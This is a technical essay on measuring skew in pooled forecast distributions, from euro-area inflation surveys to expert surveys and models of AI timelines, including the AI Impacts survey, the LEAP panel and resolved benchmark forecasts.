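The open-ended outer bins cause larger errors when inflation is extreme. In the last quarter of 2022, the average euro-area forecaster put 35% of their probability in the top bin. Suppose a forecaster gives 35% to inflation between 4% and 4.5%, 30% to between 4.5% and 5%, and 35% to above 5%. If the analyst treats the top bin as ending at 5.5% and places each probability at the middle of its bin, the skewness coefficient is zero. It rises to 0.58 if the top bin ends at 10.62%, the highest inflation rate in the euro-area data and the limit Vansteenberghe uses.

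Bowley skewness is less sensitive to the limit, but it too becomes unreliable once more than 25% of the probability lies in the top bin, because the upper quartile is then somewhere inside that bin. Vansteenberghe treats these cases as clear signs of skew and assigns them a value based on past data. The assumption is reasonable, but it means the measured skew is least reliable when upward risks are greatest.

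Changes to the bins can also look like changes in beliefs. In 2014, the US survey halved the width of its bins for one measure of inflation, and the average variance of the forecasts fell from 0.74 to 0.35. The relationship between variance and the distance of forecasts from 2% also weakened. An analyst who compared the years before and after 2012 could have attributed these changes to the Federal Reserve's new inflation objective, but the new bins were the more likely cause. Skew calculated from the same histograms should also be checked for the effects of bin changes.

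### Skew that comes from a changing panel

Even when the bins stay fixed, the skew of a survey's combined distribution can change because different people answered. The combined distribution is usually an average of whichever forecasts arrive. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the ECB's survey, and over half of them do not participate regularly (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026, *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*).

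One economist's absence can change the pooled forecast substantially, as in the earlier example of three economists. The linear pool of A, B and C has a skewness of 1.25, and its probability of inflation above 7% is 16.7%. If C misses a round, the pool of A and B has no skew and that probability falls to almost zero, even though no economist has changed their forecast.

In a panel of 50, one person has less influence, but the effects of several absences can accumulate. Johnson and colleagues find that disagreement and turnover increase during economic stress, which makes artificial changes in tail risk hard to distinguish from real ones. Regular participants also tend to make smaller errors, so those who drop in and out are not a random sample.

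When a forecaster misses a round, Johnson and colleagues keep them in the model by inferring what they might have forecast from the responses of those who did answer and from how the forecasts have been related in the past. On a core panel of 16 forecasters over nearly 25 years, this method was more accurate and better calibrated than equal weighting, especially in volatile periods with high turnover. These gains apply to the whole distribution, not specifically to its skew.

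Averaging each person's own skewness, as Vansteenberghe does, removes the skew that disagreement creates in a pooled distribution. It doesn't remove the effect of turnover, because the average still changes when someone with an unusually skewed forecast leaves. Comparing consecutive rounds using only the people who answered both guards against this.

### A skewness factor that nobody stated

Some "survey-based" measures of skew are estimated with a statistical model rather than taken from stated distributions. In *A survey-based measure of asymmetric macroeconomic risk in the euro area*, Boni, Iseringhausen and colleagues (2025) combined 110 monthly series, such as the balance of firms that expect to raise or cut production. For each series, they used past movements to estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of next month's change, then calculated Kelley skewness from these percentiles.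 They extracted the common movement across all the series, which they call the skewness factor.

The skew is therefore a model's estimate of how a survey index will move, not a person's judgement about risks to the economy. The factor is also hard to interpret, because it accounts for only about 14% of the variation in skewness across the individual series. When it falls, risks shift down for some series and up for others, though Boni and colleagues read a fall as bad news overall.

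Unlike most studies of stated skew, theirs includes an out-of-sample test. They forecast growth in euro-area industrial production and retail sales over the next three months, re-estimating the models as new data arrived. The benchmark used only past growth. The other models added the skewness factor, a "level factor" (the common movement in the survey series themselves), or both. The table shows the average score for each forecast percentile over 120 months that include the pandemic, and lower scores are better.

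| Model | 10th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Industrial production* | | | | | |
| Benchmark | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| With skewness factor | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| With level factor | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| With both | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| *Retail sales* | | | | | |
| Benchmark | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
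| With skewness factor | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| With level factor | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| With both | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The skewness factor improved forecasts of bad outcomes but worsened those of average and good ones. The model that included it was about 3% less accurate than the benchmark for both variables, averaged over the five percentiles. A policymaker who worries mainly about recessions might still prefer that model.

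The study comes closest to testing whether skew adds information beyond the central outlook when it adds the skewness factor to the level factor. For both variables, this improved scores in the lower tail slightly at most, and made the average score slightly worse. Before the pandemic, it left the scores for industrial production unchanged to two decimal places. The skewness factor had a correlation of about −0.75 with a similar measure of volatility, so some of its value in the lower tail may come from predicting wider distributions instead of more lopsided ones.

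### Whether changes in skew are predictable at all

Separating skew from volatility is also a central difficulty in research on "growth at risk", which forecasts how badly the economy could do. *Quantile combination* (Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan, 2024) traces this research mainly to Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), who estimated separate regressions for different percentiles of US GDP growth over the next year. They found that financial conditions, such as the cost and availability of credit, were especially informative about the lower percentiles. When credit tightened, the lower percentiles of the forecast moved much more than the upper ones.

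Tighter credit can increase the downside risk to growth, and barely change the upside, without making the distribution more skewed. Suppose growth in ordinary times has a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and tighter credit changes these to 1.2% and 2.5 points. If both distributions are normal, the 10th percentile falls from 0.6% to −2.0% while the 90th stays at 4.4%, and the skewness is zero in both cases.

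If the economy spends half its time in each state, growth over the whole period has a skewness of about −0.39. This skew comes from the covariance term in the formula for the linear pool, because the state with the lower mean has the higher variance. Historical growth data can therefore be skewed even if adding skew would never improve a forecast that has the right mean and variance.

Aastveit and colleagues report that Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) found that financial conditions add little information about downturns beyond indicators of real economic activity. They also doubted that any feature of the growth distribution other than its mean could be predicted reliably. On this view, financial conditions may help explain a recession afterwards, but they give little extra warning of its severity.

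Aastveit and colleagues are more optimistic about predicting the tails. They combined nine forecasts of US growth, each based on a different indicator, and gave every forecast a separate weight at each of 17 percentiles. The weights depended on past accuracy, so an indicator that predicted recessions well could get most of the weight in the lower tail without affecting the rest of the distribution. On data from 1993 to 2019, the method was more accurate than equal weights and two other common ways of combining forecasts, especially in the tails. Forecasts of the lower tail were more accurate with housing investment, building permits and consumer sentiment than with financial conditions alone.

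This shows that several indicators can give better warnings than one, but not that the improvement comes from skew, since better forecasts of the mean and variance would also improve forecasts of the tails. Aastveit and colleagues also left out percentiles below the 10th and above the 90th, partly because only one or two events in the record were that extreme, so we can learn little from the results about the worst recessions.

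## How expert distributions over AI timelines are fitted and pooled

Surveys about AI timelines collect less from each person than economic surveys do, usually three numbers instead of a histogram. The analyst draws a curve through or near each person's numbers and then combines the curves. Both steps affect the skew of the published distribution.

The best-documented case is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the October 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI has advanced so much since then that the forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the results as "coming soon". An April 2026 review,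 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The individual answers from 2023 are public, however, so anyone can redo the analysis.

### Three answers from each researcher

The survey's main question had two versions. One group of 1,714 researchers forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second group of 774 forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two milestones sound almost identical.

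Half of the respondents gave the number of years within which the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations.

The table shows how the first half answered, in years from the survey date, according to a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

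| Milestone and probability | 15th percentile of answers | Median answer | 85th percentile of answers | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| All tasks, 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| All tasks, 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |
| All occupations, 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
| All occupations, 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
| All occupations, 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |

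The median answers for tasks (5, 20 and 50 years) have a Kelley skewness of 0.33. For occupations they are 40, 70 and 100 years, which gives a skewness of zero. But the answers to each question are strongly skewed across respondents, as the means show.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, then combined the fitted curves into a single forecast using a linear pool. For tasks, the pooled probability reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. For occupations, it did not reach 50% until 2116.

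The median for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date by which the pooled distribution gave a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. The gap between the 10% and 50% dates therefore shrank from 31 years to 20, a change in the distribution's shape that the median alone does not show.

### What a gamma curve can and can't represent

A gamma distribution covers only positive values and has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. Its density after x years is proportional to x^(k − 1) × e^(−x/θ). The mean is kθ, the standard deviation is √k × θ and the skewness coefficient is 2/√k. The skewness is therefore always twice the standard deviation divided by the mean:

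skewness = 2σ/μ.

The mean and variance of a gamma curve determine its skewness coefficient, so the fitted curves contain no separate information about skew. A test of whether skew carries extra information would have to use the raw answers.

A gamma curve also can't be symmetric or skewed to the left. Suppose a respondent gave the median answers for occupations, which were a 10% chance within 40 years, 50% within 70 and 90% within 100. The gamma curve that matches the first two answers adds a right tail the respondent didn't state. It doesn't reach 90% until about 112 years, and it gives the milestone an 83% chance within 100.

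A two-parameter curve can generally match only two of a respondent's three points. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but that more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of a later date from 10% to 0.02%.

The fitting method made such errors more likely. It minimised the squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities, so fitting almost 100% to a stated 90% was penalised no more than fitting 60% to a stated 50%. When the curve fitted only two of the three answers, the one it missed was always the 10% or the 90% answer, the two that reveal skew.

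Adamczewski also tried fitting with the log loss, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and with flexible curves that pass through all three points. These changes improved many individual fits but hardly affected the pooled distribution, and he says he doesn't fully understand why. One likely reason is that most of the original fits were close enough. So the gamma curve seems to be a bigger problem for research on individual skew than for the survey's headline dates.

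Extrapolation may matter more for the far tail. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median answers for occupations were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Half of this group therefore put at least 90% of their probability after the last date in the questionnaire. A gamma curve with k = 2 fits the three median answers well, and a log-normal curve fits them about equally well, so the answers give almost no basis for choosing between the two. However, the gamma curve puts the median at 158 years and the 90% point at 366, while the log-normal curve puts them at 229 and about 1,050.

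The two formats also produced different forecasts. For tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away among respondents who received fixed probabilities and 34 years away among those who received fixed years. The published pool mixes both groups, so some of its spread comes from the questionnaire rather than from differences of opinion. If the later forecasts are wider in years, mixing the formats also adds right skew.

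### The same answers under two pools

Using the 20%, 50% and 80% dates as the three quantiles, the published pool for tasks has a quantile skewness of

(2031 + 2110 − 2 × 2047)/(2110 − 2031) = 0.59.

Adamczewski's preferred curve reaches the same probabilities in 2048, 2073 and 2103, which gives a skewness of only 0.09. However, his curve estimates something different, because it gives equal weight to the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. He also uses a median pool instead of a linear pool, and fits flexible curves instead of gamma curves.

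To isolate the effect of pooling, Adamczewski plotted both pools with the same gamma curves for six milestones: all tasks, all occupations and four individual occupations. For all six, the median pool started below the linear pool and later overtook it, so it put less probability on very early and very late dates.

The raw answers show roughly how large the difference is at the early end. Respondents with fixed years gave these probabilities that machines would be able to do all tasks:

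| Within | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |

With straight lines between these points, the linear pool reaches 20% after 11 years and 50% after 35 years. The median pool reaches 20% after 15 years and 50% after 40 years.

The fixed-probability answers are more useful for the late end of the distribution, because their medians in the first table are quantiles of a median pool. These quantiles have a skewness of 0.33 for tasks and zero for occupations, compared with 0.59 and 0.85 for the linear pools. Adamczewski's reconstruction of the linear pool for occupations reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. The comparison is rough, because the linear pools include both formats and I used their 20% and 80% dates instead of the 10% and 90% dates.

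Even so, the median pool is clearly less skewed on both questions. The change of question alone can't explain the drop to 0.09, because adding the occupation forecasts to a linear pool would have lengthened the pool's right tail.

The linear pool has such a long tail because it reaches 80% only when respondents' average probability does. If 21% of respondents gave a milestone no chance of arriving this millennium, the pool would stay below 80% throughout it, even if everyone else were certain the milestone would arrive within a decade. The median pool would still pass 80% within that decade.

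Opinions about occupations were divided in a similar way. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, so the mean was far above the median. For 2080 and 2100, large groups of respondents gave probabilities near 0% and near 100%. For 2500, most were almost certain that the milestone would have arrived, but a sizeable group doubted it, which kept the mean well below the median. The skew across respondents therefore reversed at later dates. The pattern for tasks was similar but weaker.

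Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median pool is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. He is much more confident that summaries should show the range of opinion. In his combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities of full automation ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. The 95% confidence band in the original charts is far narrower because it shows only how precisely the survey measured the average.

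He also prefers a single curve for tasks and occupations because readers tend to pick one when given separate forecasts. Of seven articles he found that cited either forecast, six gave only the one for tasks, whose median was 69 years earlier than the one for occupations.

### Pools that fail on these answers

Quantile averaging did well in some economic surveys but is useless here. It would put the 50% date for all tasks 1,310 years away, although the median answer was 20 years. With roughly 860 people answering in this format, a single answer of a million years would raise the average by more than 1,100 years.

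Taking the geometric mean of the years reduces the influence of huge answers, but a single answer of zero years would make the result zero.

The geometric mean of odds fails for a similar reason. For almost any year, many fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. A single 0% or 100% then sets the pooled probability to the same value, and if both occur the pool is undefined. Computers also store numbers near zero more precisely than numbers near one, so very high probabilities get rounded to 100% while equally extreme low ones stay above 0%. More precise arithmetic wouldn't solve the problem, because many respondents actually answered 0% or 100%.

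An analyst can get around this by replacing extreme probabilities with less extreme ones, such as 1% and 99%, but the result then depends heavily on the chosen limits. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the linear pool when the limits were about 10% and 90%. He considers those limits too strict for a survey that asked for 10% and 90% forecasts.

### A panel forecast from spring 2026

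The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better source for more recent views. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys this panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers to questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that the institute asked between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

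The definition required a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then said when they expected this to happen if it did.

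The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Given that it happened, the median forecasts for the quartiles and the median were 2039, 2050 and 2065. The Bowley skewness of these dates is

(2039 + 2065 − 2 × 2050)/(2065 − 2039) = 0.15,

so they are nearly symmetric. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

### Probability left for "later or never"

The dates are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which has a probability of 80%. The other 20% covers later agreement and the possibility that the panel never agrees. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives the overall probabilities.

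| By the year | If agreement comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the date by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 gives about 2057, seven years later than the 2050 date most readers would quote.

The 20% also increases the skew. By the same method, the overall quartiles are about 2042 and 2091, which gives a Bowley skewness of 0.36. The upper quartile is uncertain because the panel gave no dates between 2065 and 2100. If it were 2085, the skewness would be about 0.27. The 90th percentile falls in "later or never", so neither the Kelley skewness nor the mean can be calculated.

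These calculations treat the median answers as if they belonged to one person, but different people may have given them. Consider three experts:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Median date if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 2035 |
| Second | 80% | 2070 |
| Third | 90% | 2050 |

The median answers are 80% and 2050, a combination that none of the three experts gave. The first expert thinks AGI will come soon or not at all, so their overall median is after 2100. The second expert's is after 2070, and the third's is shortly after 2050. The median of these overall medians is therefore after 2070, whereas combining the two median answers would give a date in the 2050s. For the same reason, the figure of 2057 for the real panel is only a rough guide. A proper calculation would first work out each panelist's overall distribution and then pool the distributions.

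The question is about when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after AGI arrives. Some of the 20% may therefore cover futures in which AGI has arrived but half the panel still disputes it.

### How the panel estimates its pooled distributions

For most quantities, LEAP asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) fit a beta distribution to these if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma distribution if it has only one. They minimise errors in the values, not in the probabilities as in the survey of AI researchers. They then take a linear pool, weighting panelists so that the sample better reflects the population of experts.

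Murphy and colleagues warn that the tails may be unreliable, because everything outside the quartiles is extrapolation. For AGI, the three conditional dates are about 13, 24 and 39 years from spring 2026. A gamma curve that fits them closely has a skewness coefficient of about 1.5. A beta curve that ends in 2100 fits them nearly as well, but its skewness is only about 0.45. The beta curve is more appropriate for a date that must fall before 2100, but the two fits show that the skewness of a fitted curve can depend more on the analyst's choice of curve than on the expert's answers.

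The beta distribution has the same limitation as the gamma. Once its limits are fixed, its mean and variance determine its skew.

Murphy and colleagues also broke down the variance of the pooled distributions. Across all the questions in the first three surveys that let experts express uncertainty, 49% came from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. They did not report a similar breakdown of the third central moment, which would show how much of the pool's skew came from each source.

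### How a fast scenario creates skew

A forecaster may see two different futures, one in which AI progresses rapidly and one in which it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and several universities explored this in a survey on the economic effects of AI, which asked participants to forecast outcomes such as economic growth, both overall and for different speeds of AI progress. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, the survey collected answers from 121 experts (69 economists and 52 people who worked in AI industry or policy), 38 forecasters with excellent track records, and 401 members of the general public.

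The researchers illustrate their method with two invented forecasters of growth in 2030. Each gives two normal distributions, one for rapid progress with a standard deviation of 0.9 points and one for slow or moderate progress with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The last two columns of the table are derived from these numbers.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Mean growth if rapid | Mean growth otherwise | Overall mean | Overall skewness |
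|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.40% | 0.44 |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.76% | 1.93 |

B's forecast is much more skewed than A's, although B expects less of a boom and thinks it less likely. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, d the difference between the two means, and v₁ and v₂ the variances with and without rapid progress. The third central moment is then

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d³ + 3p(1 − p)d(v₁ − v₂).

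This is the earlier formula for the linear pool, with scenarios in place of forecasters. The first term is zero when p is 50%, because the two scenarios then have equal weight. When p is 10%, the fast scenario forms a long tail on an otherwise narrow forecast.

To analyse the real answers, the researchers fitted normal distributions to each participant's overall forecast and to their forecast for rapid progress, which removes any skew in the overall forecast. B's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would be about 1.7%, 2.5% and 4.1%, which are visibly skewed. Under the least-squares normal fit to these percentiles, the chance of growth above 5% is about 1%, compared with 8.7% in B's actual forecast. Most of the rapid scenario lies beyond the 90th percentile, so the fit does not account for it.

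The same step can produce impossible results. The researchers calculated the mean and variance for slow or moderate progress from the other two fitted curves. With the least-squares curve, the variance for B would be negative. The researchers excluded 22% of the AI experts' forecasts of growth in 2030 and 7% of the economists'. If inconsistencies like B's were a common reason for exclusion, the analysis may have dropped some of the most skewed forecasts.

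The table shows how the variance was divided for economists and AI experts combined.

| Outcome | Uncertainty within forecasters, given the scenario | Disagreement between forecasters, given the scenario | Differences between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 79.1% | 15.5% | 5.4% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 69.1% | 26.3% | 4.6% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 84.0% | 13.7% | 2.3% |
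| Labour force participation, 2050 | 44.7% | 51.5% | 3.8% |

Differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variance in the invented example but about 5% or less in the real data. Most experts thought that even rapid progress would change growth only modestly. Their median forecast for 2030 was 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.5% overall, a gap too small to create much skew. The median answers for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth in 2030 were 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.1%, which give a Kelley skewness of 0.03, although these too are medians of separate answers.

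Small shares of variance don't rule out important skew in individual forecasts. A 1% chance of very high growth could greatly affect the third moment, but it would lie outside the percentiles the survey collected.

Analysts who build such mixtures also need real probabilities for the scenarios. LEAP's first survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected to this. The objection is sound because someone could answer 23% either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would, and only the second forecast gives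 the rapid scenario a probability of 23%.

### Distributions from a model

The AI Futures Project derives its distributions from a model instead of a panel's answers. Its members choose a range of values for each input, run the model many times and record when each milestone arrives. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simplified version that uses three inputs to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

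Let u be the factor by which AI currently speeds up coding, D the time it takes for u − 1 to double, and U the factor at which the milestone arrives. The waiting time is

D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20. These give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. Halving the doubling time shortens the wait to 11 months, and doubling it lengthens it to 42. If those are the outer quantiles, the quantile skewness is 0.33. This skew comes from the forecaster treating half and double as equally plausible errors, not from a separate judgement about late dates. Uncertainty about the current speed-up can lengthen the tail further. If the current speed-up is 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lower limit, the wait is 44 months.

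The full model can anchor the forecast to coding speed-ups, company revenue or the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Each author weights these methods and combines the results in a linear pool. Disagreement between the methods can therefore skew even one person's distribution.

The authors then adjust the results by judgement. Halstead's version of the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown obstacles. This roughly doubled the probability of arrival after January 2035. He also capped how long some runs could take to get from the Automated Coder to an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which shortened the tail of that distribution.

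In November 2026, new evidence fell in the tail of these distributions. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive from their model, had given less than a 4% chance to a factor that high by November.

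They responded partly by keeping only the runs of the model that matched the new estimate. The median date in those runs was February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. Keeping only the runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecast later, because it implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. After weighing these results, all the authors thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

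Filtering is a sensible way to update a model, but here it relies on the part of the model with the least support. Out of 10,000 runs of Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 400 would have a speed-up of at least 1.7, so the forecast depends on what those unusual runs have in common. The low probability may also mean that the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in it but reached no firm conclusions.

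The estimate is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check most of the data. The blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

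The change was also the latest of several in the same direction. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August forecasts were slightly earlier again. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, but three revisions in the same direction are too few to show a bias.

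These forecasts can't simply be pooled with the LEAP forecasts, because the milestones differ and most of the LEAP answers predate the evidence from METR. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, while LEAP's question has no such condition. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of being reached before 2028 on that condition, but sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent that. The overall probability is then 40%, and the other ten percentage points belong in the right tail or in "never".

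## What resolved AI forecasts show about the upper tail

Forecasts of AGI will take years to resolve, but many forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue and other near-term measures of AI have already resolved. Most of them were too low. If the upper tails of those forecasts helped predict this error, the shape of the distributions contained information that the medians did not.

Underestimates of AI progress go back at least to 2021, when the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began collecting forecasts of benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, results on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems, fell in the "far right tail" of what experts and superforecasters had predicted. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were the furthest off. Accounts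 differ on whether expertise helped. The same review says machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

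| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The institute's summary gives no formula for these percentages. The first three presumably give the chance of the actual benchmark score or a higher one, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. An analyst can calculate that chance by fitting a curve to a forecaster's percentiles and measuring the probability above the result. On that reading, the MATH score fell at about the 79th percentile of the experts' forecast and the 91st percentile of the superforecasters'. The Olympiad question asked for a year, so fast progress lies in the lower tail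 of that forecast.

The experts' upper tails look adequate for the three benchmarks. A calibrated forecaster would see results as high as the one on MATH about a fifth of the time, and as high as the one on QuALITY nearly half the time. The superforecasters did worse, with all four results in roughly the most extreme fifth of their forecasts. A calibrated forecaster would have about a 1 in 600 chance of that if the results were independent, and a 1 in 5 chance if they always moved together.

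These group figures don't show whether the skew is within individual forecasters' distributions or across forecasters. If 9.3% is an average across superforecasters, each of them may have given the MATH result about that probability, or one in eleven may have been almost certain of it while the rest nearly ruled it out.

The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Stretching every forecast towards faster progress would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but worsened these. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

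### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A later survey by the website AI Digest asked where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress, and half thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts. The scores in brackets include OpenAI's o3 model, which was released while the survey was still open.

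| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
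| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On average, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have, so these forecasters' tails do not generally look too thin. However, fewer than two in five respondents to each question gave a usable interval, and those who did may have thought harder about their uncertainty. The OSWorld percentage may also be out of date, because Epoch AI raised that result from 66.3% after writing the review.

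The median was far too low only for Cybench, where it missed by 20 points, but even there 70% of the intervals included the result. This supports asking for distributions, but not necessarily paying attention to skew, because a symmetric interval from 42% to 82% around a median of 62% would also have included the result.

The Cybench forecasts were low partly because some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. That belief justifies a long lower tail, since the record stays where it is if nobody reports a better score, but it is a poor reason to lower the whole distribution.

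The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck. Forecasts made before o3 appeared had a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those made afterwards had a median about 10% above it. The two errors roughly cancelled in the combined sample.

As with probabilities, the limits of the scale affect skew. A wide distribution around 88% on SWE-Bench Verified has to skew left, and a forecast for a benchmark on which models score 2% has to skew right. Differences in skew between forecasts with different medians can therefore mostly reflect where the medians were.

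The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of the intervals contained the result. An outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains some of the error, but many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the better figure of $6.4 billion still gives only $19.2 billion. The median respondent overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the result was about 0.6%. Five of the seven numerical results were above the median forecast and two were below, which is not an unusual split.

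### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The misses of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) were more one-sided. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the model had solved 5 of 15 problems. A score of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so the model reached the 2030 forecast several years early by solving about three more problems than the 2026 forecast implied.

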